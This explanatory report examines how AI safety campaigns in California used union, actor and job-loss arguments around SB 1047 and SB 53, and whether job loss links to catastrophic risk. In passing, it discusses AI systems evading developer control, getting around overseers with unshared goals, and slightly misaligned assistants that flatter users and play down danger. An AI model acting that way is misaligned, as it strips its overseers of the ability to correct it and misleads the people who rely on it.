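# Jobs, labor and creative-worker arguments in AI safety campaigns

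## What do AI safety campaigns ask for, and why do they talk about jobs?

In AI safety campaigns, advocacy groups seek laws to prevent disasters that artificial intelligence could cause or make possible, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid. In the United States, these campaigns have worked largely through state legislatures, especially California's. Since 2024 they have sought allies among unions, performers and Democratic politicians, partly by making arguments about work.

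In the best-known alliance, SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and broadcasters, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in September 2024 and urged him to sign SB 1047. The bill did not deal with acting jobs, but would have made developers of the largest AI models test for and guard against dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), the union instead cited fake pornography and the theft of likenesses as dangers its own members had faced. SAG-AFTRA had also endorsed a separate bill on copies of performers that was awaiting Newsom's decision, so it was not backing SB 1047 for lack of a bill closer to its members' work. Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

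### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. California set a more precise definition in SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after his veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the enacted text. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before are classed as "large" and face stricter requirements.

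The same act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

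That definition doesn't include job loss. A company that replaces ten thousand clerks with software may do them great harm, but the act doesn't require anyone to foresee or report the layoffs.

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers about to vote on the bill, classes labor-market disruption as a "systemic" risk. It takes that category from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts that sorts the risks of frontier models into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. The analysis also counts workforce displacement among the harms that have already begun, and calls large-scale harm from malicious actors or from loss of human control "less-established". The bill is almost entirely about the less-established harms, which partly explains why campaigners would want to mention jobs.

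The campaigns mostly ask for laws that impose duties on AI developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, to be able to shut a model down, and to undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 keeps the disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. In this report, catastrophic-risk provisions are clauses of this kind, and a frontier AI bill is one that consists mainly of them.

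### Who is involved

In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it helps shape the bill and campaigns for it. Three groups sponsored SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, is an advocacy group that young people founded and still largely run. Economic Security California Action came to AI from campaigning on incomes and corporate power. The Secure AI Project works on AI safety law. So the law already had an economic-policy organisation among its sponsors before any union signed anything.

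The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit known for a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, cosponsored SB 1047, and its Action Fund is its lobbying arm. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands, wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, which goes much further than disclosure.

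SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, some of them very famous. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which also supported SB 1047, has nearly two million, including care workers, janitors and public employees. SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, whose California body is the California Federation of Labor Unions.

### Framing, and how two grievances become one campaign

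Framing means stressing one side of an issue so that an audience sees it as a certain kind of problem. A campaign can present the same AI model as a weapons risk or as a threat to jobs. Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how protest movements frame issues, and *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews their findings. A movement has to name a problem and someone to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act. A frame is more likely to catch on if it fits its audience's everyday experience than if it seems abstract and distant. Most people have a job, so arguments about work may fit their experience better than arguments about pathogens.

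A campaign can try to connect groups that have separate grievances, which sociologists call frame bridging. The term goes back to Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986). *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* drew on fieldwork in religious, peace and neighborhood movements. The grievances have to be compatible in outlook, and the people who hold them must have had no organised connection before. Benford and Snow's example is a West German campaign of the late 1980s against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, whose activists linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. The researchers who studied it proposed that the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can reach, provided the problems are "plausibly connected to one another". This is a hypothesis from a comparison of two campaigns,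 in a very different setting from AI legislation in California, but the proviso is the part that matters for AI. An actor who has found a cloned copy of her voice online and a researcher afraid of engineered viruses can agree that AI companies need outside rules, but they may agree on very little about which rules.

In frame extension, which is closely related to bridging, a movement takes up its prospective supporters' concerns as if they were its own. Benford and Snow reported that this often starts quarrels inside the movement over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. People who fear that talk of jobs will dilute AI safety campaigns have a similar worry, but it covers the text of bills as well as conflict within the movement.

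### Three economic framings

An economic framing presents AI as a threat to people's livelihoods. Campaigners tend to mix three versions of this framing, which should be considered separately because evidence about one may not apply to another.

- Job loss: "AI will do your work, and your employer will stop paying you for it."
- Worker protection: "Software should not hire you, watch you or fire you without rules that your employer has to follow."
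- Consent and pay for creative workers: "Nobody may copy your voice or face without asking you and paying you."

Speakers rarely keep to one framing. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, has called AI tools "an existential threat to our livelihood and art", which is mainly the first framing with some of the third. In the same sentence he acknowledged that the tools could also augment his members' work. By "existential" he meant a threat to careers, but AI safety campaigners use the word for the end of humanity, and a listener could easily miss the difference. The actor Sean Astin used only the third framing when he testified for SAG-AFTRA about "consent, compensation and control" over digital likenesses.

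AI safety campaigns can cite a union's support without making an economic argument. In *Help spread the word!*, an appeal to social-media creators, the SB 1047 campaign said that Big Tech was pressing for a veto and claimed that 80% of Americans supported the bill. It included SAG-AFTRA's endorsement as a news item but did not mention jobs. Performers took a similar line in their open letter to Newsom, at least in the passage that the Los Angeles Times (2024) quoted, which was about "grave threats from AI" that used to be science fiction.

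### Three kinds of law

SB 53 is a frontier AI bill that has become law. New York's legislature passed another in 2025, the RAISE Act, with higher penalties than SB 53 and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Digital replica laws require consent before anyone recreates a person's voice or likeness by computer. California has two, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which Newsom signed at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in September 2024. AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent to the use of a replica, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. The actors had been asking for these protections. The California Senate approved AB 2602 by 37 votes to 1, and Crabtree-Ireland called it "one of our top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

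A workplace AI law governs how employers use AI to do things like hire, monitor or dismiss staff. In New York, for example, SAG-AFTRA and other entertainment unions promoted three bills that would require film and television employers to be more open with workers, the state and consumers about their use of AI.

Particular framings do not always go with particular kinds of law. When Newsom signed the two digital replica laws, he presented them as worker protection, saying "our North Star has always been to protect workers" (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). A letter on the website of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) asked him to sign both SB 1047 and a bill on disclosing the material companies use to train AI. Training material matters to people who sell their voices, so it is hard to tell from the letter alone which bill led the signatories to sign it.

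### What would count as an answer

People disagree about whether economic arguments broaden the coalition behind frontier AI bills and whether they shift the focus of legislation away from catastrophic risk.

A list of supporters is weak evidence of what each group in the coalition did. The committee staff's list of registered supporters for SB 53 includes SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, a district council of iron workers and many AI safety groups, but not SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. The staff warned that some organisations might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments, and the list does not show whether a union sent lobbyists or only a form letter. The dates of a group's actions are better evidence. SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor about SB 1047 in September 2024, after the legislature had passed it in late August. By then he could only sign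 or veto the bill, so the letter came too late to change its text.

Changes to legislation can take several forms. Crowding out happens when new demands take attention, time or space in a bill away from catastrophic-risk provisions. Substitution happens when a politician passes a narrower law that satisfies part of the coalition in place of a broader one. The order of events does not show that Newsom made such a trade in September 2024, when he signed the replica laws and vetoed SB 1047 within two weeks. In his veto message he gave other reasons, chiefly that the bill covered only the largest models and did not consider how risky their uses were. A carve-out is an exemption that satisfies one group. It can weaken a bill, but it can also rescue it, because that group may then stop opposing the rest. Preemption happens when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, and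 it could wipe out state laws of every kind.

The direct way to test whether new allies crowd out safety provisions is to compare a bill's provisions before and after they joined, but other pressures can also change a bill. An earlier version of SB 53, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured and required independent audits from 2030. The final version lowered the threshold to 50, which widened the act's reach, but it dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. These cuts don't show that the unions crowded out safety provisions, because the committee's staff attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns", and the registered opponents were mostly business and technology associations,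 while the unions supported the bill.

The text did give representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations" three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster. In their account, the staff don't connect those seats with any of the cuts. Lost time and attention are harder to trace than deleted clauses, because a legislature keeps no record of meetings that senators' aides didn't hold.

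## Why did actors and other unions back California's SB 1047?

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 on 9 September 2024, the day the legislature sent him the bill. The union had taken no part in the debate before then, and the bill did not address the copying of performers, the union's main worry about AI. SAG-AFTRA's leaders and the celebrities who joined them said little about jobs and mostly argued that very powerful AI could endanger everyone, and that the state should not let the companies that make it regulate themselves.

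### What the bill would have done

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models made by further training one of these, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. When the bill was before the state Assembly in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis, described the models it targeted as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

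The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

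Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily have found elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure the developer could shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. Before release, it would have to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year and a senior executive would sign a statement of compliance. The developer would have 72 hours to report a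 safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify any customer who used enough of it to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could have sued developers that broke these rules, seeking damages, court orders and, in some cases, penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would have been up to $10 million and then $30 million. Developers had a duty to take "reasonable care", so they would not have been liable merely because somebody did harm with their model. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety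 protocol with those of other companies that made similarly powerful models.

SB 1047 would not have dealt with what performers had been through. A fake nude picture of an actress would not have counted as a critical harm under the bill, and the bill did not cover a voice-cloning tool that cost less than $100 million to train. Its duties fell on the companies that build and host models, so a film studio that used a model to replace its extras would have had no new obligations.

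### How the campaign unfolded

The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 before the Assembly committee took it up in June. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day. That week the Senate also passed two digital replica bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which SAG-AFTRA called legislative priorities. In support of those bills, Jodi Long, the union's Los Angeles president, testified on AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, lobbied the governor's office. Variety reported after the veto of SB 1047 that the union had stayed out of the debate over that bill while it was in the legislature.

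According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the legislature presented SB 1047 to Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September. SAG-AFTRA's letter, from its Sacramento lobbyist Shane Gusman, is dated the same day. The next day, the union asked its members on X to support the bill. Two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, also sent Newsom letters around that time.

On 17 September Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles and signed both replica bills beside Fran Drescher, the union's president. Under AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a producer replace a performer's own work with a digital copy is valid only if it describes the intended uses reasonably specifically and a lawyer or a union represented the performer. AB 1836 bars using a dead person's voice or likeness in a replica without the estate's consent, and it removed earlier exemptions for film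 and television. These laws built on the contract that ended the actors' 118-day strike in 2023. That contract requires studios to get a performer's informed consent to use a replica and to pay for that use.

Newsom also spoke that week at Dreamforce, a San Francisco technology conference, where Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce, interviewed him on stage. Newsom said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also said he worried about its "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

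More than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter on 24 September urging Newsom to sign the bill. The signatories included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, J.J. Abrams, Drescher, Fisher, the union's chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and 12 members of its national board. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

### What the performers argued

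In the union's letter, Gusman cited fake pornography of its members and argued that policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public". He called SB 1047 "a measured first step". The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told Variety that members had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". He said SB 1047 was the bill that dealt with only the most powerful and expensive systems, and he suggested starting with sensible protocols there.

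This is an argument by analogy. Performers had seen a technology spread before anyone wrote rules for it, and they didn't want the same thing to happen to the public with something more dangerous. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it depends on the analogy, because the letter described different harms from those the bill addressed. A law on fake pornography would have done more for someone who cared only about that problem. NOW's reasoning had the same gap, but its president, Christian Nunes, gave a broader reason for support, telling The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

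The artists argued less from their own interests. They thanked Newsom for the replica laws, then wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* reported that they cited an earlier letter by more than 110 current and former employees of the top AI companies, who had warned about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. In the rest of their letter, the artists appealed to Newsom as voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) quoted their criticism of the bill's "billionaire opponents" and their hope that Newsom would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

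Signatories differed a good deal in how seriously they took the risk of catastrophe. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor who had been on the union's negotiating team during the strike, took it very seriously. He compared Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI, with the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer*. Sean Astin, who had just finished a master's degree in public administration, wrote Newsom his own long letter, arguing that SB 1047 was the only bill that would regulate the largest models and the computing clusters of "giant tech companies".

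The comedian Adam Conover backed the bill in a video while dismissing much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He objected that the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them. The bill's authors did worry about models escaping human control, but Conover could support it because he distrusted the same companies. Nearly all the performers seem to have shared that distrust, whereas their views on catastrophic risk ranged from George's to Conover's.

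### Was job loss part of the case?

Supporters rarely cited job loss. Neither the union's letter nor the artists' letter mentions it in the passages the press quoted, and Astin, George and Conover gave other reasons. The clearest exception is Mark Ruffalo, one of the most prominent supporters. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) reported a post in which he listed job loss among the dangers of AI, alongside terrorist attacks and deepfakes.

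SAG-AFTRA did talk about jobs elsewhere. When Newsom signed the replica laws, Drescher said that AI threatened "workers in all fields, in all industries everywhere", according to the union's website, although the two laws only protect performers' control over their own voices and faces. The union did not make the argument about jobs for SB 1047, which concerned the public at large. This may have been tactical, because Newsom had just been praised for protecting actors and a second request on their behalf would have sounded greedy. Another possible reason is that the bill had no provisions on employment, so a claim that it would save jobs would have been easy to refute.

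Jobs may still have been part of the motive. George called actors "the canaries in the coal mine" and said the strike had made them acutely aware of how much AI would change. A union that had just spent 118 days on the picket line, partly over AI, was more inclined than most to distrust AI companies. On this reading, the threat to their livelihoods made actors receptive to warnings about AI, and they then appealed to the governor on public safety grounds.

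The behavior of other entertainment groups suggests that fear for one's livelihood was not enough on its own to bring a group into a campaign about catastrophic risk. The Writers Guild had also gone on strike over AI in 2023, but according to Variety no Hollywood union besides SAG-AFTRA got involved in SB 1047. The Concept Art Association represents people who design characters and settings for films and games, many of whom have had their work used to train models that can replace them. It was a main supporter of a different bill, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose their training data. Unlike these groups, SAG-AFTRA had members who had dealt with fake pornography and stolen likenesses, and very famous members whose endorsement the campaign could use.

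The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) supported both AB 2013 and SB 1047. It sent Governor Newsom a joint letter with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, in which they based their case on rights and accountability. They cited a fall in Americans' trust in AI systems from 50% to 35% and said both bills were the result of negotiation and compromise. NAVA didn't mention that voice actors are among the workers AI can most easily replace.

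### The other unions, and who recruited whom

SEIU had joined long before the actors. The Assembly committee's analysis for the 18 June hearing lists 39 registered supporters, and SEIU's California council is the only union among them. Most of the rest were AI safety groups, small technology companies and investors. SEIU, which represents care workers and janitors, had no obvious stake in rules about bioweapons.

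*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund published on the day of the veto, lists SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters. The last three were not on the June list, so they probably joined in the summer or in September, although such lists are often out of date. The sponsors gave no dates or reasons for any of these unions' support. In June the committee's staff quoted letters from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and a group of labs and start-ups. All three wrote about safety and innovation, not work.

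Changes to the bill may help explain why the unions backed it. Between June and the end of August, the legislature changed both the bill's safety rules and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

| | Version before the Assembly committee, June | Final version, August |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
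| Oversight | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A nine-member board, with no separate division |
| Outside audits | From 2028, by accredited auditors | Every year from 2026 |
| Maximum first penalty | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor | 10% of the cost of computing power |
| Planning CalCompute | Consultants from laboratories, universities, professional associations and business | A 14-member consortium whose members could come from "impacted workforce labor organizations", among others |

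The final version also required the planners to recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the state's existing public-sector workforce. A public employees' union would want such a clause, and the labor federation might well have asked for seats in the consortium. The timing is the only evidence that unions influenced either clause. Both clauses were weak, because the bill didn't reserve a specific number of seats for unions and the whole CalCompute section would have taken effect only if the state budget funded it.

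The labor clauses and the safety rules were in different parts of the bill, and nothing suggests that the legislature traded one for the other. The pressure on the safety rules came from industry. The Verge reported that the legislature amended the bill in direct response to complaints from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic then wrote that the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Not every change weakened the bill, as one would have started yearly audits two years earlier.

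It is clearer who helped the celebrities than who recruited the unions. According to *Help spread the word!*, the sponsors offered social-media creators custom talking points, draft scripts and feedback on their videos. In their statement on the veto, they offered journalists interviews with Fisher, Astin, George, Ruffalo and the actress Frances Fisher, through an address at the Center for AI Safety. So by late September the campaign and the actors were working closely together. But the performers also had their own views, according to a person in touch with them, who told The Verge that one signatory had written the open letter and that many had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections. In the remarks that Variety printed, neither Gusman nor Bennett said who had first approached the union.

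Among the sponsors, Economic Security California Action was the most natural contact for organised labor because it came from campaigns about income and corporate power, but it didn't make a jobs argument. The headline of its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) is about the "accountability of Big Tech", and in the text the group regretted the loss of "basic safety guardrails" and of CalCompute. Its director, Teri Olle, blamed the power of a wealthy industry that wanted to keep things as they were.

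### Did the support make a difference?

SAG-AFTRA's support made no difference in the legislature because the union endorsed the bill after the last vote, so the actors could influence only Newsom's decision. SEIU backed the bill before then, and a large union's support may have reassured some Democrats, but the Senate had already voted for it almost unanimously.

The week before the artists' letter, Newsom encouraged people to think that decision was open by telling the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". The bill's sponsors said that more than 4,000 supporters called his office in September and that 77% of California voters backed the bill. Newsom also had reason to listen to some of the letter's signatories. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and he, Rhimes, Mark Hamill and Alyssa Milano had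 been among his prominent supporters when opponents tried to recall him from office in 2021.

Governor Gavin Newsom's public remarks had already suggested that he leaned against the bill. At Dreamforce, a week before the artists wrote to him, he said that California dominated AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He asked which of the risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and said he couldn't solve for everything. The artists answered that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction. They had no special knowledge of the subject, which is presumably why they cited the AI companies' employees.

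Newsom also had support for a veto within his own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who represent parts of Silicon Valley in Congress, urged a veto, as did London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. Besides Pelosi, eight of California's Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047. Pelosi, Khanna and Lofgren argued that it could stifle innovation and pointed to work that Congress was already doing on AI. Newsom, who had national ambitions, could therefore side with the technology industry without breaking with his whole party, since Pelosi and other prominent Democrats disagreed with the unions and film stars who backed the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, and the industry warned that companies would leave the state.

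Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, didn't mention actors, unions or any other supporter apart from the bill's author. His main objection was that regulating only the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules better grounded in evidence.

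Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the governor was criticising it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time for amendments. The objections do call for opposite changes, but someone who wants to regulate uses of AI instead of the size of models could consistently hold both. Rules based on use would exempt harmless uses of a large model and cover dangerous uses of a small one. They would also have suited performers better, because the tools that imitate them don't need to be the largest models.

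Newsom's veto message suggests that SAG-AFTRA's evidence may have done little to help the bill. He pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI. Fake images of actors and copies of their voices are risks of that kind, so he could accept the union's whole account of its members' experience and reply that he had already dealt with the problem.

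Five days before the veto, an anonymous person in touch with the artists told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public would believe he had signed all the AI bills they cared about, and that he would then veto SB 1047. If they were right, he was using the replica bills as a substitute for SB 1047. The evidence is thin, because it is one anonymous source's account of how unnamed people felt, and the source also said that others still trusted the governor.

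Newsom had good reasons to sign the replica bills regardless of his plans for SB 1047. AB 2602 had passed the Senate with only one vote against it, the actors had won public sympathy during their strike, and the laws required little of the AI companies that were fighting SB 1047. If he hoped the ceremony would quiet the union, it failed. Drescher, Fisher and Crabtree-Ireland all stood with him at the signing, then signed the artists' letter a week later. By then they had their own laws, so they had little left to bargain with. They also had nothing more to gain for their members from SB 1047, which is the best evidence that they meant what they wrote.

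## How do campaigners link job loss to catastrophic risk, and does the link hold?

Some campaigners go further than the performers who backed SB 1047. They claim that job loss and catastrophe are parts of the same problem, and that anyone worried about job loss therefore has reason to act on catastrophic risk.

Campaigners give four separate reasons for linking job loss to catastrophic risk. They argue that the same companies cause both harms, that the same technical ability makes both possible, that people who lose their work lose power over firms and governments, and that workers run into the harm before anyone else does. Someone could accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and they don't all support the same policies.

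Most of the dispute is about loss of control, a catastrophic risk that the online essay *Alignment is not all you need* defines as AI systems not trying to do what people want them to do.

### The same companies

In the simplest version of the argument, a race between unaccountable companies causes both harms. PauseAI has built a campaign on this argument. Its *AI is not just coming for your job* starts with OpenAI's stated aim of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the campaign, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI share this aim and advertise it to investors, so job loss is the purpose of the race, not a side effect. The text then discusses software that decides who gets a job, a loan or bail, and researchers who admit they don't know how to keep more capable systems under human control.

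The argument has three premises. The first is that companies are racing to build the most capable AI. The second is that no outside body can make them prove a system is safe before they release it. The third is that companies in this position will release systems without considering the effects on workers or anyone else. If all three are true, outside oversight of developers should reduce both job loss and catastrophic risk. SB 53 weakens the second premise only slightly, because it requires developers to publish their safety plans but not to prove that their systems are safe.

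In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an opinion piece from April 2026, Alex McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers the "symptoms". McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, says the disease is a set of unaccountable investors and executives who are gathering enormous power in their companies. The comedian Adam Conover backed SB 1047 for much the same reason.

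But job loss doesn't require carelessness or a race between developers. A single developer that tested its models rigorously would still sell one that could keep a company's books, and employers would still buy it. Safety work may even speed up displacement, because employers will more readily give a clerk's work to a model that reliably follows instructions. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that training models on human feedback, a standard method for getting them to behave as people want, has arguably been crucial to their commercial success.

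The race between AI companies does explain the speed of automation. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that competition leads companies to release models without enough testing, and that automation is outpacing society's ability to adapt. They borrow the programmers' term "technical debt", meaning a quick solution that creates more work later, and compare AI developers to reckless drivers who have insurance.

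Campaigners cite a 2024 study of online labor markets as evidence of displacement. Posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators did. These are freelance jobs, which clients can cut faster than employers can dismiss staff. The figures don't show whether a slower or better-tested release would have saved the work. Testing a chatbot for bioweapons knowledge, for example, doesn't stop clients from replacing a writer with it.

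### The same capability

A different argument concerns what the systems can do, whoever builds them:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly all human work.
2. That work includes writing software, breaking into and defending computer networks, persuading people, and developing AI.
3. A system with those skills could get around its overseers if it pursued goals they didn't share.
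4. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system's goals match theirs.

A system that could do everyone's job could also escape human control. PauseAI relies on this argument when it tells workers that AI companies want systems "more capable than humans across every domain". In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini expects advanced AI to make cyberattacks cheap, cause mass job loss and concentrate wealth and power. All three follow from systems that do human tasks for less money than humans.

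Carlini's list also shows where the argument is weakest. He worries that "AI employees" will never refuse an unethical request. A human clerk may refuse an illegal order, and a company that replaces its clerks loses that check. This is a real link between job loss and the abuse of power, but it depends on a system under its owner's complete control, the opposite of loss of control. Although both dangers involve the same capability, loss of control also requires the mismatch of goals in the fourth premise.

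Job loss and catastrophe can also require quite different levels of AI ability. Software can replace a call center's staff without being able to outwit its operators, and a model might help someone design a pathogen while it was still too unreliable to run a payroll. Mass unemployment could therefore come too late to warn people that AI has become dangerous, and layoffs today don't show that a system is close to escaping human control.

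Job loss and catastrophic risk overlap most closely in AI research. If AI systems take over that work, researchers lose their jobs and fewer people understand the next system well enough to stop it. For most other jobs, the argument shows only that one very capable AI system could cause both kinds of harm, which is a good reason to track how capable these systems are becoming.

### Lost leverage

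In the most ambitious argument, job loss is a step toward catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment", and Jedlička (2026) summarizes and then criticizes their account in *Why do we need social singularity*. In this scenario, people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state until they can't get it back, without any AI system seizing power.

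The first premise is that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Competition then pushes firms and governments to hand more decisions to AI, because those that keep slower humans in charge fall behind. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others, since someone without an income has less political influence and less say over what companies produce.

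In the 2023 actors' strike, for example, the studios settled partly because they couldn't make films without actors. If they could have used synthetic performers instead, they might have waited the strike out. A union leader will grasp this argument faster than any other in the debate, because it describes what happens to a strike when the employer can replace the strikers.

Several writers on AI risk have taken up this idea. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that democracies have so far survived automated propaganda. Across seven datasets from X, researchers classed about 20% of the accounts in major political discussions as bots, and about 43% during the 2020 US election. The essay considers a shift in the balance of power between citizens and their rulers the more fundamental danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)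 includes a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, companies use it everywhere, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford to meet basic needs. The paper classes this as an unintentional risk that arises from many AI systems at once.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, contains the best objection. Even if wages vanish, people will still own the companies, land and machines, and will receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Presidents and chief executives would have excellent AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. So unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what its owners want, most people would lose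 power to a small number of other people. The notes' own guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The notes also include an attempt to repair the argument. With some twenty frontier companies and hundreds of others adapting their models, firms might sell slightly misaligned AI because customers like being flattered, and people might come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. This version is more plausible, but it still depends on misalignment.

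I find the objection persuasive about who ends up with the power.

The possibility that a few humans stay in charge does much less damage to the argument's appeal to workers, because people who can no longer put any pressure on an employer or a government gain little from having humans in control. That possibility does change the predicted catastrophe from loss of control to oligarchy, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 was written to prevent.

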